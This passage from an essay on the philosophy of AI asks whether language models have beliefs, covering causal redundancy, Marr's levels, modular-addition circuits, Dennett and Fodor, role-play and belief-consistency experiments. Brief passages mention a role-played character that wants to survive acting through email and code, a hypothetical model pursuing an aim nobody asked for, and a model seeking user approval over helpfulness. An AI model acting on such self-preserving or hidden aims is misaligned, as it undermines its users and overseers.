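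This is a reasonable way to decide what a thing is for, but we learn little from it about how the thing works. Knowing that a thermostat is for keeping rooms comfortable doesn't settle whether it has beliefs about them. The argument also oddly implies that a model is only a next-word predictor on the day before its later training begins, even though it might already contain most of the knowledge it later uses to answer questions.

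Their second argument is better. Imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. "It predicts the next token" doesn't explain why the first is good at naming pitchers from the 1970s and bad at explaining how to whisk an egg, because the second model predicts the next token too. The two models learned from different texts, which already explains more than the slogan does. But a model doesn't have access to those texts when it replies, so the difference must now be in the weights. Grzankowski and his co-authors describe it as a network of associations among tokens, which holds information about grammar and possibly about meaning.

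They compare the slogan to the "gene's-eye view" of evolution, on which natural selection acts only on genes. The philosopher David Hull distinguished replicators, such as genes, which get copied, from interactors, such as organisms, whose success or failure decides which genes get copied. Biologists need both concepts. Similarly, a model produces a sentence one token at a time, but we also need to explain why the whole sentence makes sense. Someone who accepts this could still fall back on the claim that the model "only associates words", but would then have to show that associations are enough to explain what it can do.

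### Why a model says that it is sad

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, published conversations in which the company's language model LaMDA said that it was aware of its existence and felt "happy or sad at times". A much simpler explanation for these statements is that people write about their feelings all the time, and a model that has learned to continue human text will do the same, whether or not it has feelings. Shevlin calls this the causal redundancy argument. He takes it more seriously than the architectural argument because it is a rival account of how the words came about, rather than another description of the same process.

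The argument is really about evidence. Suppose we think there is a 5 per cent chance that a certain model can feel lonely. Suppose also that it would say it was lonely in 30 out of every 100 conversations about loneliness if it could feel lonely, and in 30 out of 100 if it couldn't. When it says that it is lonely, the chance that it can feel lonely is now

(0.05 × 0.3) / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 0.05,

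which is what we thought before. By the same reasoning, if developers have trained a model to say that it has no feelings, its denials tell us nothing either.

Models also produce plainly false descriptions of themselves. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had a version of its model Claude run a small shop in its offices. The model wrote that it had visited an address in person and that it would deliver orders wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". It has no body, so it could do neither, though a person running a shop might well say such things.

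Shevlin thinks the causal argument doesn't apply equally to people, because they learn their concepts through long contact with the world and with each other. A child learns the word "sad" from other people, but the adults around her can see whether she is crying and correct her when she misuses the word, so her use of it becomes connected to how she feels. A model that learns from text written by people gets no such correction. This is a reason not to rely on the model's own claims to have mental states, though, as Shevlin says, it isn't strong evidence that the model has none.

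The argument mainly undermines ascriptions based on what a model says about itself, especially about feelings and bodily sensations, and weakens those based on its other behaviour much less. Suppose a programming assistant runs a test, closes the file it was editing and opens another. If we say it has concluded that the bug is in the second file, our evidence is what it did after the test, and we would expect it to have acted differently if the test result had been different.

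Training also explains why the assistant opened the second file, in the sense that training produced its weights. But this doesn't make every other explanation redundant, any more than Ben's schooling makes it redundant to say that he worked out the factors of 51. The question is whether training could have produced the behaviour without producing the psychological state. It is easy to see how it could in the case of sadness, because a model can predict what sad people write by having information about when people say they are sad, without being sad itself. But to predict the answers to sums it has never seen, the model needs some way of adding. So training offers an alternative to explaining the behaviour by a feeling, but not to explaining it by a calculation. A model's information about the capital of France is more like the calculation, though whether having this information amounts to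 a belief is a further question.

Some of a model's statements about itself could also require a psychological explanation. Shevlin allows that a state may be worth positing if the model reports it accurately. For example, a model might say "I'm not sure" before most of the questions it gets wrong and hardly any of those it gets right. Training on human text explains how the model learned the phrase, but not why it uses the phrase mostly before wrong answers. The model might have learned only which subjects people find difficult, so a good test would use questions that are easy for people and hard for the model, or the other way round.

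### Finding Marr's levels in a trained network

Shevlin's reply to the architectural argument relied on Marr's levels, but it isn't obvious what those levels are in a system that nobody designed in detail. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026) proposes methods from cognitive science for each level. Many of its results concern GPT-4, a model from 2023, so they are more useful as examples of the methods than as a guide to what current models can do.

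At the computational level, McCoy and colleagues start with the training objective, because people chose it and know exactly what it is. A system that learned to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where this ought to make no difference. In 2024 they tested this by asking GPT-4 to count the letters in a list. It was right 97 per cent of the time when there were 30 letters and 17 per cent of the time when there were 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. A model that said "30" for every list of about that length would have scored 100 per cent and zero, which isn't very different from GPT-4's results. In another test, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages in a simple cipher when the message was a likely sentence, and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words.

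These results partly support the slogan. Someone could have foreseen the errors from the objective of next-word prediction alone, but not from the description "it is counting the letters". But the objective doesn't explain how GPT-4 managed to decode any unlikely messages.

Another method is to compare a model's answers with an ideal solution. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 50 per cent, the chance of wind at 40 per cent and the chance of both at 30 per cent should put the chance of at least one at 50 + 40 − 30 = 60 per cent. GPT-4's estimates systematically broke rules like this one, in a pattern similar to the one psychologists have found in people.

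At the algorithmic level, Ku and colleagues use experiments that psychologists designed to study representations without examining the brain, such as asking which things seem similar. When researchers asked GPT-3 about pairs of musical notes, the similarity fell as the notes got further apart but rose again when they were an octave apart. The arrangement of notes that best fits these judgements, as with people's, is a spiral staircase with each note directly above the same note an octave lower. Causal redundancy is a problem here too, because plenty of human writing says that notes an octave apart sound alike. The result shows that GPT-3 had this information but is weaker evidence about how the model represented it.

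The results of an experiment on models that handle both images and text are harder to explain in this way. These models easily find an object that differs from the others in one feature, such as a red square among blue ones. When only a combination of features sets the target apart, as with a red square among red circles and blue squares, they get worse as the number of other objects increases. They also make mistakes like reporting a red circle after seeing a red square and a blue circle. This suggests that they process many objects at once and mix up which features belong to which object. They could hardly have copied that pattern of errors from photo captions.

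Ku and colleagues put artificial neurons and the connections between them at the implementation level. Researchers study these by changing activations and seeing what happens to the output.

Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, objects that Marr's scheme is a "leaky abstraction" when applied to language models, and that anyone who draws a line between two levels has to argue for it. For example, the same network can run on different chips, so we could equally call the chips the implementation and the network's arithmetic the algorithm. Ku and colleagues accept that neural networks blur this line. McClamrock suggests that what counts as an implementation depends on which procedure we started with. On that view the problem is fairly harmless, because we only have to say which procedure we mean.

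The computational level is harder to specify. Shoppers agree on what a cash register is for, but a language model's goal can be described in several ways. Suppose someone types "What is the capital of Australia?" If the model's goal is to predict text, a good continuation might be "What is the capital of Brazil?", since questions like this often come in lists. If its goal is to follow instructions, it should answer the question. If its goal is to do the task in the prompt, then the goal here is to name a capital city, and it changes with the next prompt.

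Each of these descriptions helps to explain something different. Text prediction explains why GPT-4 did better with 30 letters than with 29. Training to follow instructions explains why an assistant answers a question instead of adding another. The task explains why "Canberra" is right and "Sydney" is wrong, even if many people write "Sydney". Predicting the next word was the goal of training, and the trained network may have met that goal by learning to do thousands of different tasks. It would therefore be wrong to insist that next-word prediction is the only real description at the computational level and to dismiss the other two as imprecise.

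*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, offers a more detailed scheme that classifies explanations by level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. Marr's three levels leave out temporal scope, which matters a great deal for a trained system. The slogan is about how a network came to do something rather than how it does it now. Scope of generalisation also matters, because an explanation that is correct for one network may be wrong for another that does the same job.

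The paper applies its scheme to two topics. One is "grokking", in which a network at first gets only its training examples right and much later learns to get new ones right too. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied grokking in small networks that had learned to add numbers on a clock face, and found out how the trained networks did the sums.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Adding "modulo 12" means adding as we do with hours, so that 7 + 9 is 4. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add modulo 59 and found that they didn't all use the same method. The two main methods are easier to follow with 12 numbers.

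Both methods begin by placing the numbers around a circle, 30 degrees apart. The first, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, adds the angles. Seven is at 210 degrees and nine is at 270. Together they make 480 degrees, which is one full turn plus 120, and 120 degrees is the position of 4. The network stores each position as a pair of coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle, so it has to add angles by multiplying coordinates:

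cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

For 7 and 9, this gives (−0.87 × 0) − (−0.5 × −1) = −0.5, which is the cosine of both 120 and 240 degrees. The matching formula for the sine gives 0.87, which rules out 240.

The second method, the Pizza, uses the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. The midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the direction of 8. The midpoint of 1 and 3, which also add up to 4, lies in the direction of 2. Since 2 and 8 are opposite each other, both midpoints are on the same line through the centre, as is the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 4. Each of the twelve possible answers has its own line, and the network outputs the answer whose line is nearest to the midpoint. The method is called the Pizza because the points nearest to each line form two opposite slices of the circle.

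With a single circle, the Pizza cannot distinguish one pair of opposite numbers from another. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, where all twelve lines cross, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10. With one circle, each method gives the correct answer the following score.

| Sum | Correct answer | Clock's score for it | Pizza's score for it |
|---|---|---|---|
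| 8 + 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 + 9 | 4 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 6 + 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 + 11 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza's score is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. The real networks avoided the problem by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. In one network that used the Pizza, two numbers that differ by 10 are almost exactly opposite each other on one circle but only about 43 degrees apart on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted this network to one of its circles, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 91.4 per cent when it had three.

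Which method a network learned depended on details of its design. The Clock requires multiplying one input by another. A network can do this with attention, which adjusts how much each part of the input counts. The network that learned the Pizza had fixed attention, so it couldn't easily multiply. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which the network's simple units can compute.

So neither the task nor the training objective, which was the same for both networks, determines the algorithm. If both networks get every sum right, we can't identify their methods from their answers, but we can from their scores, because the Pizza's score for the correct answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula for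 about 75 per cent.

"It only predicts the sum" is true of both networks, but it doesn't explain why one network's predictions are less confident for some pairs than for others. To explain that, we have to describe how the network represents numbers and how it uses these representations, so the explanation is psychological in the sense used here. The explanation doesn't ascribe any beliefs to the network, and ascribing them wouldn't improve it.

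Later work has questioned whether the two methods are different. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem. We can add 7 and 9 modulo 12 by working with remainders. The two numbers leave 1 and 0 when divided by 3, so their sum leaves 1. They leave 3 and 1 when divided by 4, so their sum leaves 0. Each remainder alone fits several numbers from 0 to 11, but only 4 fits both. This doesn't work exactly modulo 59, because 59 is prime, but each of a network's circles can still narrow the answer down to a rough set of candidates, and several circles together pick out one.

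*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) supports a similar conclusion. A position on one circle and a position on another together define a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Taking the midpoint, as the Pizza algorithm does, projects this surface onto a flat disc. The paper concludes that networks trained on this task probably do arrive at similar solutions, though it considers no other task.

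McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that search a road map in the same order but store their lists of junctions differently. Whether we call these one algorithm or two depends on what we want to explain. The abstract description predicts that the number of circles a neural network needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus, whichever method it uses. But we need to know that a network uses the Pizza to predict that, with a single circle, it will fail on 1 + 7 and succeed on 7 + 9.

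## Is talk of a model's beliefs true, or a useful fiction?

We can explain how a small network adds numbers around a clock face without saying that it believes anything, but the word "believes" is harder to avoid with a large language model. Suppose an assistant says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, corrects a user who has written "Sydney", and includes Canberra when planning a tour of the world's capitals. The sentence "It believes that Canberra is the capital" sums up this behaviour and helps us predict where the assistant will say the Australian parliament is. Philosophers disagree about what would make that sentence true, and some think it is true only within a fiction, as "Hamlet believes his uncle is a murderer" is.

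Whether the intentional level is independent of mechanism depends on what makes it true that a model has a belief. If it is enough that attributing the belief predicts the model's behaviour well, then two networks that would behave alike in every situation have the same beliefs, and no discovery about their internal workings could show otherwise. If a belief has to be an internal state of a certain kind, one of those networks might believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia while the other doesn't.

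### Two views of belief

Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires predict its behaviour well enough if we assume it is rational. Davidson thought that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker believes. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can predict well in this way is a believer in the fullest sense.

Chisholm's circle doesn't worry people who hold views like this. Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire together. Roughly, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would get you what you want if that belief were true.

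One risk of interpretationism is that it attributes beliefs to too many things. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, note that some versions might imply that a thermometer has beliefs, and that Dennett avoids this by ascribing beliefs only when doing so explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. Block's conversation machine is a harder case, because its replies fit Aunt Bertha's beliefs perfectly. An interpretationist must either accept that the machine believes what she believes or add a condition about its internal workings, which would bring interpretationism closer to the rival view.

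The rival view is representationalism, on which believing something involves having an internal state that carries that content and plays the right causal role. Fodor set three conditions for a theory to be about beliefs and desires. It must posit states that can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied, and those states must cause things. The generalisations of everyday psychology must also be largely true of them, for example that people who expect rain and want to stay dry tend to take umbrellas. So representationalists also need behavioural evidence, but they don't think it is enough.

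### When is a pattern really there?

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argued that even if beliefs are just whatever we ascribe in order to predict, they are real in roughly the way that centres of gravity are, rather than convenient fictions. Nobody could cut a chair open and find its centre of gravity, but knowing where it is helps us predict when the chair will tip over. He contrasted this with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost, which has just as exact a location but is not useful for anything.

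Dennett printed six rectangles of 900 dots each to show what makes a pattern real. A program drew the same five black bars in every rectangle and added a different amount of random noise to each. The bars are almost perfect in one rectangle, blurred but visible in several, and impossible to detect in the noisiest.

Suppose you want to send someone an exact copy of a rectangle. You can always do it with 900 bits, one for each dot. Alternatively, you can describe the bars and then list the exceptions. On Dennett's test, a pattern is real if there is some description of the data that is shorter than the dot-by-dot list. How much the bars save depends on how many dots are wrong. If the proportion is *p*, then by a standard result in information theory the most efficient way of listing the exceptions takes, on average, about

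900 × [−*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)] bits.

Describing the bars themselves might take a few dozen more.

| Dots that are wrong | Bits needed for the exceptions | Is "five bars, except..." shorter than 900 bits? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 73 | Yes, much shorter |
| 10 per cent | 422 | Yes |
| 25 per cent | 730 | Yes, but not by much |
| 50 per cent | 900 | No, slightly longer |

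So the bars are really there even when a quarter of the dots are wrong, and they would still be there if nobody could see them. If we wrote the same 900 bits as a string of letters and digits, hardly anyone would notice a pattern, but the shorter description would still exist. We also don't always need an exact copy. Often we only want to know that there are five bars with a quarter of the dots wrong, and that description is very short.

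Dennett thought that beliefs and desires are patterns in what people do. People forget things, change their minds and press the wrong button, so predictions based on their beliefs will often fail, but a pattern can be real even if it has exceptions.

His other main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of squares, each of which is on or off. At each step, a square with exactly three of its eight neighbours on will be on, a square with exactly two stays as it was, and every other square will be off. This rule determines everything that happens, and none of it is hidden. But some groups of squares behave like objects. A "glider" made of five squares moves diagonally across the grid, and an "eater" can destroy a glider in four steps. If you know about gliders and eaters, you can predict roughly what will happen without applying the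 rule to every square, though your prediction may fail if stray squares disrupt these patterns.

You could build a chess-playing computer out of such objects. Dennett quotes an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing a computer like this would need about 10<sup>13</sup> squares. If each were a millimetre wide, the screen would be about three kilometres across. You could predict the computer's next move by applying the rule to trillions of squares over hundreds of thousands of steps, or just work out the best move. Someone with all of a language model's weights may have a similar choice.

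Dennett's argument shows that we can describe something real by talking about beliefs, even if no particular part of the system is a belief, but it doesn't show that "belief" is the best word. Someone who knew how the chess program worked could say that it plays the move with the highest score, which might be just as short and more accurate. The usefulness of the intentional stance also depends on which expectations we bring to it, as one reader commented on *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post that recommends the stance for language models. We can say that a thermostat "wants" the room to be warm without expecting it to make long-term plans, but we would expect a person to make them. Saying that a language model wants something therefore doesn't tell us very much until we find out which of our usual expectations hold for it.

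### Does success at prediction point to something inside?

Fodor thought we can predict people so well from their beliefs and desires because people have beliefs and desires inside them. Shevlin quotes Fodor's remark that there is no reason to suppose that everyday psychology's success is "obtained by cheating". Dennett compares the mind, as Fodor sees it, to a program that draws a perfect pattern of bars and adds noise to it. On this view, behaviour looks untidy because slips of the tongue and other errors obscure the perfect pattern behind it.

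Dennett replied by drawing similar bars in a different way. He started with dots that were only somewhat denser in five places, with no edges. A second program then repeatedly chose a small strip at random and gave every dot in it the colour that most of them already had. Sharp edges gradually appeared, although there had never been a perfect original. Dennett thought something similar could happen with beliefs. The state of someone's brain may be complicated and indefinite, but she has to put it into words, and "Yes, I think he's honest" sounds much more definite than whatever led her to say it.

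Fodor also argued that thoughts have structure. Anyone who can think that Anna trusts Ben can also think that Ben trusts Anna, and people can understand an endless number of sentences they have never heard. He and Pylyshyn explained these abilities by proposing that thoughts, like sentences, are made of parts that the mind can rearrange. On this view, a state that carried the information that Anna trusts Ben wouldn't be a thought unless it had separate parts for Anna, Ben and trusting.

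The evidence on whether language models meet this condition is mixed. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) mentions the "reversal curse", which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described. A model trained on statements that A is B often couldn't answer questions about what B is. But Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network that combined familiar elements in new ways about as systematically as people do. Passing such tests wouldn't prove that a network's states have constituents, since Fodor's critics think that other kinds of state could produce the same abilities.

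If we can predict a language model's behavior by attributing beliefs to it, that is weaker evidence that it has beliefs than it would be for a person. The model learned from an enormous amount of text by people who had beliefs and desires, so it might imitate the way they write without having beliefs itself. But we can examine a model's internal states much more easily than a person's, so we don't have to rely on this evidence.

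Dennett and Fodor also disagree about whether there is always a fact about what a system believes or wants. Suppose one researcher thinks an assistant wants to help its users, and another thinks it wants them to approve of its answers. Their predictions usually agree, because people tend to approve of helpful answers. When the predictions differ, each researcher is right about half the time, and neither can find a way to improve her theory. Dennett thought two interpretations of a person could be in this position permanently, and that there might then be no further fact about which one described her real beliefs and desires. Fodor would say that at least one of the researchers is wrong, because the assistant's internal states determine what it wants.

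### Following a character

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds (2023) proposed that we think of an assistant as playing a character, so that we can use everyday psychology without deciding whether the model has beliefs. We understand Hamlet by asking what he believes and wants, without assuming he was a real person. Similarly, we can say that the assistant "thinks" the user has made a mistake, and use this to predict what it will write next.

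The best example in "Role play with large language models" is the game of twenty questions. If a person says "I'm thinking of an object", we assume she has one in mind. A language model that produces the same sentence may not have chosen an object. Suppose its answers so far have established that the object is alive, smaller than a dog and not a pet. If we ask it to reveal the object, the answer might be "a hedgehog", but if we generate the answer again, it might be "a frog". Both fit the earlier answers, but there was never a fact about which animal the model had in mind. A system built on a language model can avoid this if it can keep private notes, because it could write "hedgehog" at the start and stick to it.

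Thinking of the assistant as a character also makes sense of statements that would be very strange as sincere reports. For example, the shop-running model promised to wear a blazer, which a human shopkeeper could do. But Shanahan and his co-authors thought role-play could still do harm, because a model playing a character that wants to survive can have real effects if it is able to send emails and run programs.

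They offered role-play as a helpful way of talking about models and were careful not to claim that models have no mental states. Shevlin discusses a stronger view, which he calls "mere roleplay", that it is useful but never literally true to say a model has beliefs.

He objects that people will find it hard to keep this up. A novel doesn't reply to its readers, but companies design many chatbots to say "I", express emotions and build relationships, all of which encourage users to stop treating the conversation as fiction. In a 2025 survey by the Collective Intelligence Project of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious. Believing that a chatbot is conscious is different from believing that it has beliefs, but the result suggests that many people do stop treating the conversation as fiction. This is a good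 reason not to rely on users to remember that the story is fiction. It isn't evidence that the story is true, though, because people can believe a fiction.

### Does a role need a player?

Shevlin's other objection is more serious. When an actor plays an angry man, we can predict what the character will do by supposing that he is angry, even though his anger is fictional. This works because the actor has real beliefs and desires. He knows how angry people behave and intends to behave like one. If a language model has no beliefs or desires at all, there is nobody to play the part, and it is unclear why treating it as a character should work so well. Shanahan and his colleagues recognised this problem themselves.

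The best reply is that the people who wrote the training text supplied what an actor otherwise would. Their beliefs and desires left patterns in what they wrote, and a model that has learned those patterns can continue them. If people who have lost their keys usually write that they are looking for them, the model's characters will too. Nobody has to intend this. Shevlin compares it to a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment of what came before. The story often makes sense, although no one planned it.

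Shevlin thinks this reply works for models that have only learned to continue text, because they drift from one voice to another. He finds it less convincing for assistants, which keep a fairly stable personality, search the web, respond to what they find and cooperate with other programs.

The stable personality doesn't seem to be much of a problem for the reply, because developers train assistants to behave consistently. If the original text can explain many characters without a player, the later training can explain why one of them appears so often. It is harder to explain why the programming assistant opens a different file after a test fails. The result of a new test isn't in its training text, so something in the system has to register the failure and affect what the assistant does next.

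The reply seems to show that we need states that track the situation and guide what happens, but not an actor who intends to portray anyone. Someone who thinks the assistant is merely role-playing can accept this and say that these states belong to the machinery that produces the character. A novelist, for example, can keep track of her heroine's belief that a letter was forged without believing it herself. But the assistant's information about the failed test guides both what a character says and what the whole system does to a real file. This makes it more like the novelist's own belief that her pen has run out of ink than like her heroine's belief about the letter.

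### Arguments that models have beliefs

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) take literally the claim that language models answer questions and make suggestions. They then rely on connections between mental capacities, for example that answering a question implies knowledge, and knowledge implies belief. This way they don't need to settle on a theory of belief first, but a critic can reject the literal reading. We also say that a calculator gives the right answer, without concluding that it believes anything. To explain why a language model is different, we would need to say more about how its answers are connected with each other and with what it does, which is what theories of belief are about.

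As interpretationists, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) ask which desires would make sense of what ChatGPT does. A natural candidate is a desire to be helpful, which could explain why the model writes a poem for one user and corrects another's spreadsheet. A desire to produce likely text wouldn't obviously favour a correct spreadsheet over one with a common mistake.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They split the question into whether language models represent the world and whether the models have stable enough dispositions to act. They think language models do represent the world. One of their main examples is a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers then trained simple programs, called probes, to work out the position from the model's activations alone.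 The probes were wrong about whether a square was black, white or empty only 1.7 per cent of the time. A probe might pick up information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the activations to match a different position, and the model's moves changed to fit the new position.

A model can represent something without believing it. When it writes a story set on a flat earth, for example, it presumably represents the earth as flat. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have beliefs and desires, but think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that they do. If slightly rewording a prompt makes a model give a different answer or pursue a different goal, it is hard to say what the model believes or wants. They suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or that the varied behaviour might come from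 a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user. The second suggestion needs independent evidence, because almost anything a model does could count as an attempt to please someone.

They find stronger evidence in programming agents, which can make a plan, write code in several files, test it and try something else when it fails. But they note two complications: the agent's goals come from the user, and it often starts each session without any memory of earlier ones. Neither seems decisive. An employee can want to finish a report because her manager asked for it, and a man with severe amnesia can believe that a cup is in front of him. They also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that training gives models a collection of shallow tendencies that can conflict. This is a better reason for doubt. If different tendencies take over whenever the wording changes, there may be no set of desires that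 explains what the agent does.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some agents meet even Fodor's conditions. They discuss a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023, in which each resident had a file of English sentences recording what it had observed and what it wanted. A program gave the relevant sentences to a language model, which wrote the resident a plan for the day. One resident, whose file included the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party, went around town inviting the others and asking what they would like to do there. The sentences in these files can be true or false, they affect what the residents do, and everyday psychology predicts their effects fairly well. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that these agents have beliefs and desires, and that they think in English.

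Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument seems to rely on what Dennett calls a loan of intelligence, because a sentence about a party does nothing until the language model reads it. They could reply that the beliefs belong to the whole agent, including the language model. But they would still have to show that the language model uses the sentence as a person uses something she believes, and doesn't merely write what someone with that goal might do.

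Shevlin suggests that language models may be "minimal cognitive agents", which have beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps few other mental states. He admits that on some accounts of belief they would clearly not qualify as believers. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, for example, hold that it is part of the nature of beliefs that evidence against them makes people uncomfortable. But he thinks we could look for something more general that people and language models share. Similarly, a biologist who studies vision in all animals won't define it by the cells that vertebrates use to detect light, because insects use a different kind.

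Shevlin also doubts that belief is all or nothing. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, but they often don't try to find out where the real person has gone. Some philosophers think this state is between believing and imagining. Similarly, a language model's states might resemble beliefs in how they combine to support new conclusions, but differ in how long they last or whether they involve any feeling. A chess computer's states would be much less like beliefs, because they are useful only for chess.

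David Chalmers (2025) proposed a more neutral vocabulary. A system has a "quasi-belief" that Canberra is Australia's capital if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it. Interpretationists will say that quasi-beliefs just are beliefs, and representationalists will say that something may be missing, but both can agree that the system has the quasi-belief. The term is convenient for predicting what the system will do. It doesn't settle whether the intentional level is independent of mechanism, because that question is about beliefs, and quasi-beliefs are independent of mechanism by definition.

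### What would count against each view?

An interpretationist who thinks the assistant believes that Canberra is the capital should change her mind if the ascription stops predicting what the assistant does, or if a simpler description predicts it just as well. She can't keep making excuses for the ascription indefinitely. Dennett's example of going too far is insisting that a woman didn't think a gun was loaded because she took the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates. The assistant's internal workings don't directly count for or against the ascription. That makes it easy to test, but it also means she couldn't withdraw it just because the assistant turned out to work like Block's machine, and many people would reject interpretationism for this reason. Dennett also claims that there may be no fact about which of two rival interpretations is right. This would be less plausible if researchers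 kept finding internal states that clearly favoured one of them.

A representationalist should deny that the assistant has the belief if no internal state carries the information about Canberra, or if changing that state makes no difference to what the assistant does. She should also be doubtful if the state affects its answers to quiz questions but not the tours it plans. If researchers found nothing like beliefs in a model whose behaviour everyday psychology predicted very well, this would also weaken Fodor's argument that people must have inner beliefs, because it would show that such predictions can succeed without them. He could reply that people, unlike the model, didn't learn their behaviour by imitating a vast amount of text.

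The strongest evidence against the view that it is all role-play would be aims that stay the same when the character changes. Suppose a model plays a pirate, a doctor and a rival company's assistant, and in each role steers the conversation towards the same result, which nobody asked for and which the developers never trained it to seek. It would be natural to say that the model itself has this aim, not just the characters it plays. If its aims changed completely with each role, that would support the role-play view.

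Shevlin accepts that we might not find anything important that people and language models share. His view is otherwise hard to test, because if a model turned out to be worse at revising its opinions than we thought, he could say that its states were a little less like beliefs. To make his view easier to test, he would have to say in advance which similarities matter most. Chalmers's claim that a model has quasi-beliefs would be in doubt only if we couldn't interpret its behaviour consistently. Everyone discussed here, including those who think talk of beliefs is a fiction, expects such talk to help us predict what language models do, and would have to explain why if it didn't.

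## Does ascribing beliefs predict what language models do?

If an assistant believes that a patient probably has kidney disease, it should say so when asked how likely the disease is, and it should also be inclined to recommend a test and to accept a bet that the patient is ill. If its answers to these questions were unrelated, ascribing the belief to it would help us very little in predicting what it would do next. So one way to test whether ascribing beliefs is useful is to ask a model many questions about the same case and see how well some of its answers predict the others.

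### One number for sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) did this with nine models and 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first domain, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of an unfinished game of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a certain player was one. In the third, it read about a social-science experiment and judged whether the average result would be higher in one group than in the other.

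The model answered 16 questions about each case, three about how likely something was and 13 about what to decide. One of the 13 asked only for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 also gave a threshold for acting, in one of three ways. Some stated it directly, such as screening the patient if the chance of disease was at least one third. Others offered a bet that gained two points if the patient had the disease and lost one point if not, or described missing a case as twice as bad as screening a healthy person. These three examples should all lead to the same decision. If the chance of disease is *p*, the bet breaks even when 2*p* = 1 − *p*, or *p* = 1/3.

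Smolin and Wilder then assumed that all 16 answers to a case depended on a single hidden number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. They estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

A single number can predict any set of decisions if we can use it however we like. For example, 0.1101001000110 could record 13 decisions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. It would predict every decision perfectly but have nothing to do with kidney disease. Smolin and Wilder therefore required the chance of acting to rise with the hidden number for every decision, a condition called monotonicity. If the model becomes surer that the patient is ill, it must become more likely to screen him and more likely to accept each of the bets. If a model followed its belief exactly, its 13 decisions would change from no to yes and never back as the belief rose from 0 to 1, so at most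 14 of the 8,192 possible patterns of decisions could occur.

Real models are less exact, so the formula gives a chance of acting. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 0.4 means odds of 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. If we leave out an offset that allows for a general tendency to say yes or no, the formula for decisions with a stated threshold is

odds of acting = (odds of the belief ÷ odds of the threshold)<sup>slope</sup>.

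The slope measures how closely the model's decisions follow its belief. For example, if the belief is 0.4, its odds are 2/3. With a slope of 3 and a threshold of one third, which has odds of 1/2, the odds of acting are (4/3)<sup>3</sup>, or about 2.37, giving a chance of about 0.70. With a threshold of one half, which has odds of 1, the odds of acting are (2/3)<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.30, giving a chance of about 0.23. (One half is only for illustration, since the experiment used thresholds of 5, 10, 20 and 33.3 per cent.)

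| Threshold in the question | Slope of 1 | Slope of 3 | Slope of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 73% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 33.3 per cent | 57% | 70% | 95% |
| 50 per cent | 40% | 23% | 2% |

The weaker models' decisions were only loosely related to the hidden number, as they would be with a slope of 1. The stronger a model was, the closer it came to acting whenever its belief was above a certain level and never when it was below.

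### How well the number predicts

Smolin and Wilder measured success mainly by concordance, which compares pairs of patients, one whom the model chose to screen and one whom it didn't. Concordance is the proportion of these pairs in which the prediction gave the first patient the higher chance of being screened, so guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and those for the weak ones scored much lower. Using two hidden numbers for each case instead of one made almost no difference.

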